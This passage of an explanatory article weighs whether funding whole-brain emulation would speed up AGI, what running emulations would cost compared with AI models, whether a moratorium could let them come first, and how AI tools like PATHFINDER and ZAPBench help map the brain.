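If he is right, the risk depends mainly on which part of an emulation people work on. Wiring diagrams would help AI developers relatively little, while accurate rules for how synapses learn could help them a great deal. An emulation with fixed synapses would therefore reveal less that they could use than one that can learn, but it couldn't train itself.

The forum analysis estimates the size of the spillover and finds it tiny. It assumes that neuroscience contributes 3 percent of progress in AI and that $100 million is about 7 percent of what the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience. Spending that amount on emulation would then bring AGI forward by

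0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days = 0.8 days

The 3 percent comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in AI. Neuroscience directly contributed to only two of them, the idea of a neural network in 1958 and a type of image-recognition network in 1989. The analysis also includes a scenario in which neuroscience has a 20 percent chance each decade of a sudden breakthrough worth five years of AI progress. Its contribution would then be 10 percent instead of 3, and the $100 million would bring AGI forward by about two and a half days.

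History can't settle this dispute, because the opponent of emulation research agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't yet got far enough to be worth copying. The calculation also treats all relevant neuroscience as equally likely to produce a breakthrough, whereas a project that set out to discover the brain's learning rules would presumably be more likely to find them. If $100 million bought even a 1 percent chance of bringing AGI forward by five years, the expected effect would be 18 days. Schons expects a fly emulation alone to cost $100 million. At 0.8 days per $100 million, a $30 billion human project would bring AGI forward by about eight months, although much of that money would go on microscopes and storage, from which AI developers would learn very little.

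### Whether a more intelligent emulation could compete

An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour to run and thought at one to five times human speed would produce an hour's worth of human thought for $8,000 to $40,000. The forum analysis compares this with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work. It also calculates that the 20,000 processors needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. It relies on a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 processors for AI by the end of 2027, one percent of which could run 50 emulations.

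Computing should be much cheaper by the time a human emulation exists. If its price halved every two and a half years, computing that costs $40,000 today would cost about $90 by the late 2040s. But AI would become cheaper at the same rate, so an emulation would still cost as much as thousands of copies of a model of today's size.

An emulation needs a lot of computing power because it has to reproduce the brain's machinery as well as its thinking. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does. The forum analysis estimates that emulating a brain would take several hundred times that. Much of the brain's activity also controls the body and has nothing to do with abstract thought. The emulation's owners could train a smaller network to imitate it, but they might have to run the emulation for years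 to give the network examples of how a person's beliefs and habits change.

A few more IQ points wouldn't make up for these drawbacks if AI systems already reasoned better than any person. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that faithful emulations would soon disappear in any case. An employer would prefer workers that never lost interest in the task and didn't count as people, so it would keep altering its emulations until they were no longer recognisably human. The discussion's opening contributor assumes that experiments on emulations would be very cheap, perhaps cheap enough to run billions of them. That is badly wrong at today's prices, since 40 pairs of hour-long runs would cost $3.2 million. The argument about incentives is sounder, because employers would have reason to adopt whatever alterations worked, whether or not the emulation wanted them.

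The contrary hope is that an emulation would be worth having for its values. It would begin as a particular person, and if it became more intelligent in small steps, it might still care about other people as an AI system trained from scratch might not. Even the opponent of emulation research hopes that a true human emulation would increase its own intelligence and use it to protect humanity from dangerous AI.

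According to the forum analysis, emulations would probably arrive after AGI, so they would get there first only if everyone stopped improving AI systems that were already better and easier to improve. The author thinks this is unlikely without a worldwide moratorium. The author also argues that an emulation might not be more trustworthy than AI, because developers can already inspect and test language models in detail, while even small chemical changes can alter a person's character.

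The second reason is weaker than the first. An emulation's owners could inspect its state too, though they might understand it less well. People also have far more experience judging human character than judging AI, but that experience is with people who have unaltered brains, so it would become less useful with each improvement to the emulation.

How long a moratorium would have to last depends on when it began. If it began today, it would have to hold for more than 20 years to reach Schons's date. A moratorium with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would survive for 22 years only about a third of the time. If it began once AI could do most of the neuroscience, it might need to last only a year or two, but governments would then be trying to restrain AI when it was most valuable and perhaps already dangerous. The forum analysis gives a guess of about 1 percent for the chance that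 emulations would be useful for safety and that the world would also agree on a moratorium. Schons became interested in emulation because he hoped it could help give AI human values, but he is less certain of that now because AI has developed so fast.

Self-improvement would still have value to the emulation itself, even if AI systems could already think more clearly. A person living as software might want to think better for their own sake, just as people still study mathematics that computers can do better.

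### Whether AI could supply the missing understanding

AI already does one laborious part of neuroscience. After a computer has traced the neurons in a scan, people have to find the places where it has cut one neuron in two or joined two together. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which includes a network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. The network assesses whether joining two fragments would produce something that looks like a real neuron. Asimov Press says this reduces the human work by a factor of about 80. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, which would come to about 300 billion hours for a whole brain. An 80-fold reduction would still leave nearly 4 billion hours, or a year's work for almost two million people. Schons and many other experts expect AI to take over nearly all of this correction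 soon.

Tracing neurons produces a map of the brain but doesn't explain what each neuron does. AI may be able to help with that too. In March 2025, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google released ZAPBench, a public test that scores programs on how well they predict the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. They expected to finish the wiring diagram of the same fish in 2026. Because the scoring is automatic, AI systems that write and improve programs could work on models of the fish's brain as they already work on other software. They might still be unable to explain the brain, since a network can make excellent predictions without anyone understanding how it makes them.

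If researchers learned to infer a neuron's behaviour from a scan, as Zanichelli and colleagues hope, AI could fill in most of the parameters of a human emulation. The emulation might behave correctly, but its owners would be no closer to knowing which parameter to change to make it more intelligent.

Even a very intelligent AI would need data that nobody has collected yet. To learn the slow update rules, researchers need many examples of how a given type of neuron changes over hours after a given input. Ordinary brain scans can't provide these, because each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules would fit the same average. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and examine their molecules afterwards. The forum analysis estimates that this would cost about $100 million for a million measurements and $5 to $10 billion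 for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many are needed. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, which greater intelligence wouldn't change. AI could choose more informative experiments, or replace some of them with simulations of individual molecules. Those simulations currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more per measurement, but better algorithms could greatly reduce that cost.

If AI did work out how the brain reasons, people could improve an emulation without understanding how it works themselves, though the improvement would still depend on the AI system's understanding. Even partial understanding would help, because it would improve guesses about which changes to try and so make selection among copies more productive.

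An AI system that understood how the cortex learns could use that knowledge to design better AI without emulating a brain. It could run the cortex's learning algorithm without the rest of the brain's machinery and scale that algorithm up as far as the hardware allowed. Major redesigns of an emulated brain would therefore become possible at about the time they stopped being the best way to get a more intelligent mind. By contrast, knowing only that one type of receptor should be slightly more active could help the owner of an emulation but would be of little use to AI developers, whose networks have no such receptor. If an emulation runs before AI overtakes people, its early improvements are more likely to be small adjustments of this kind than redesigns.
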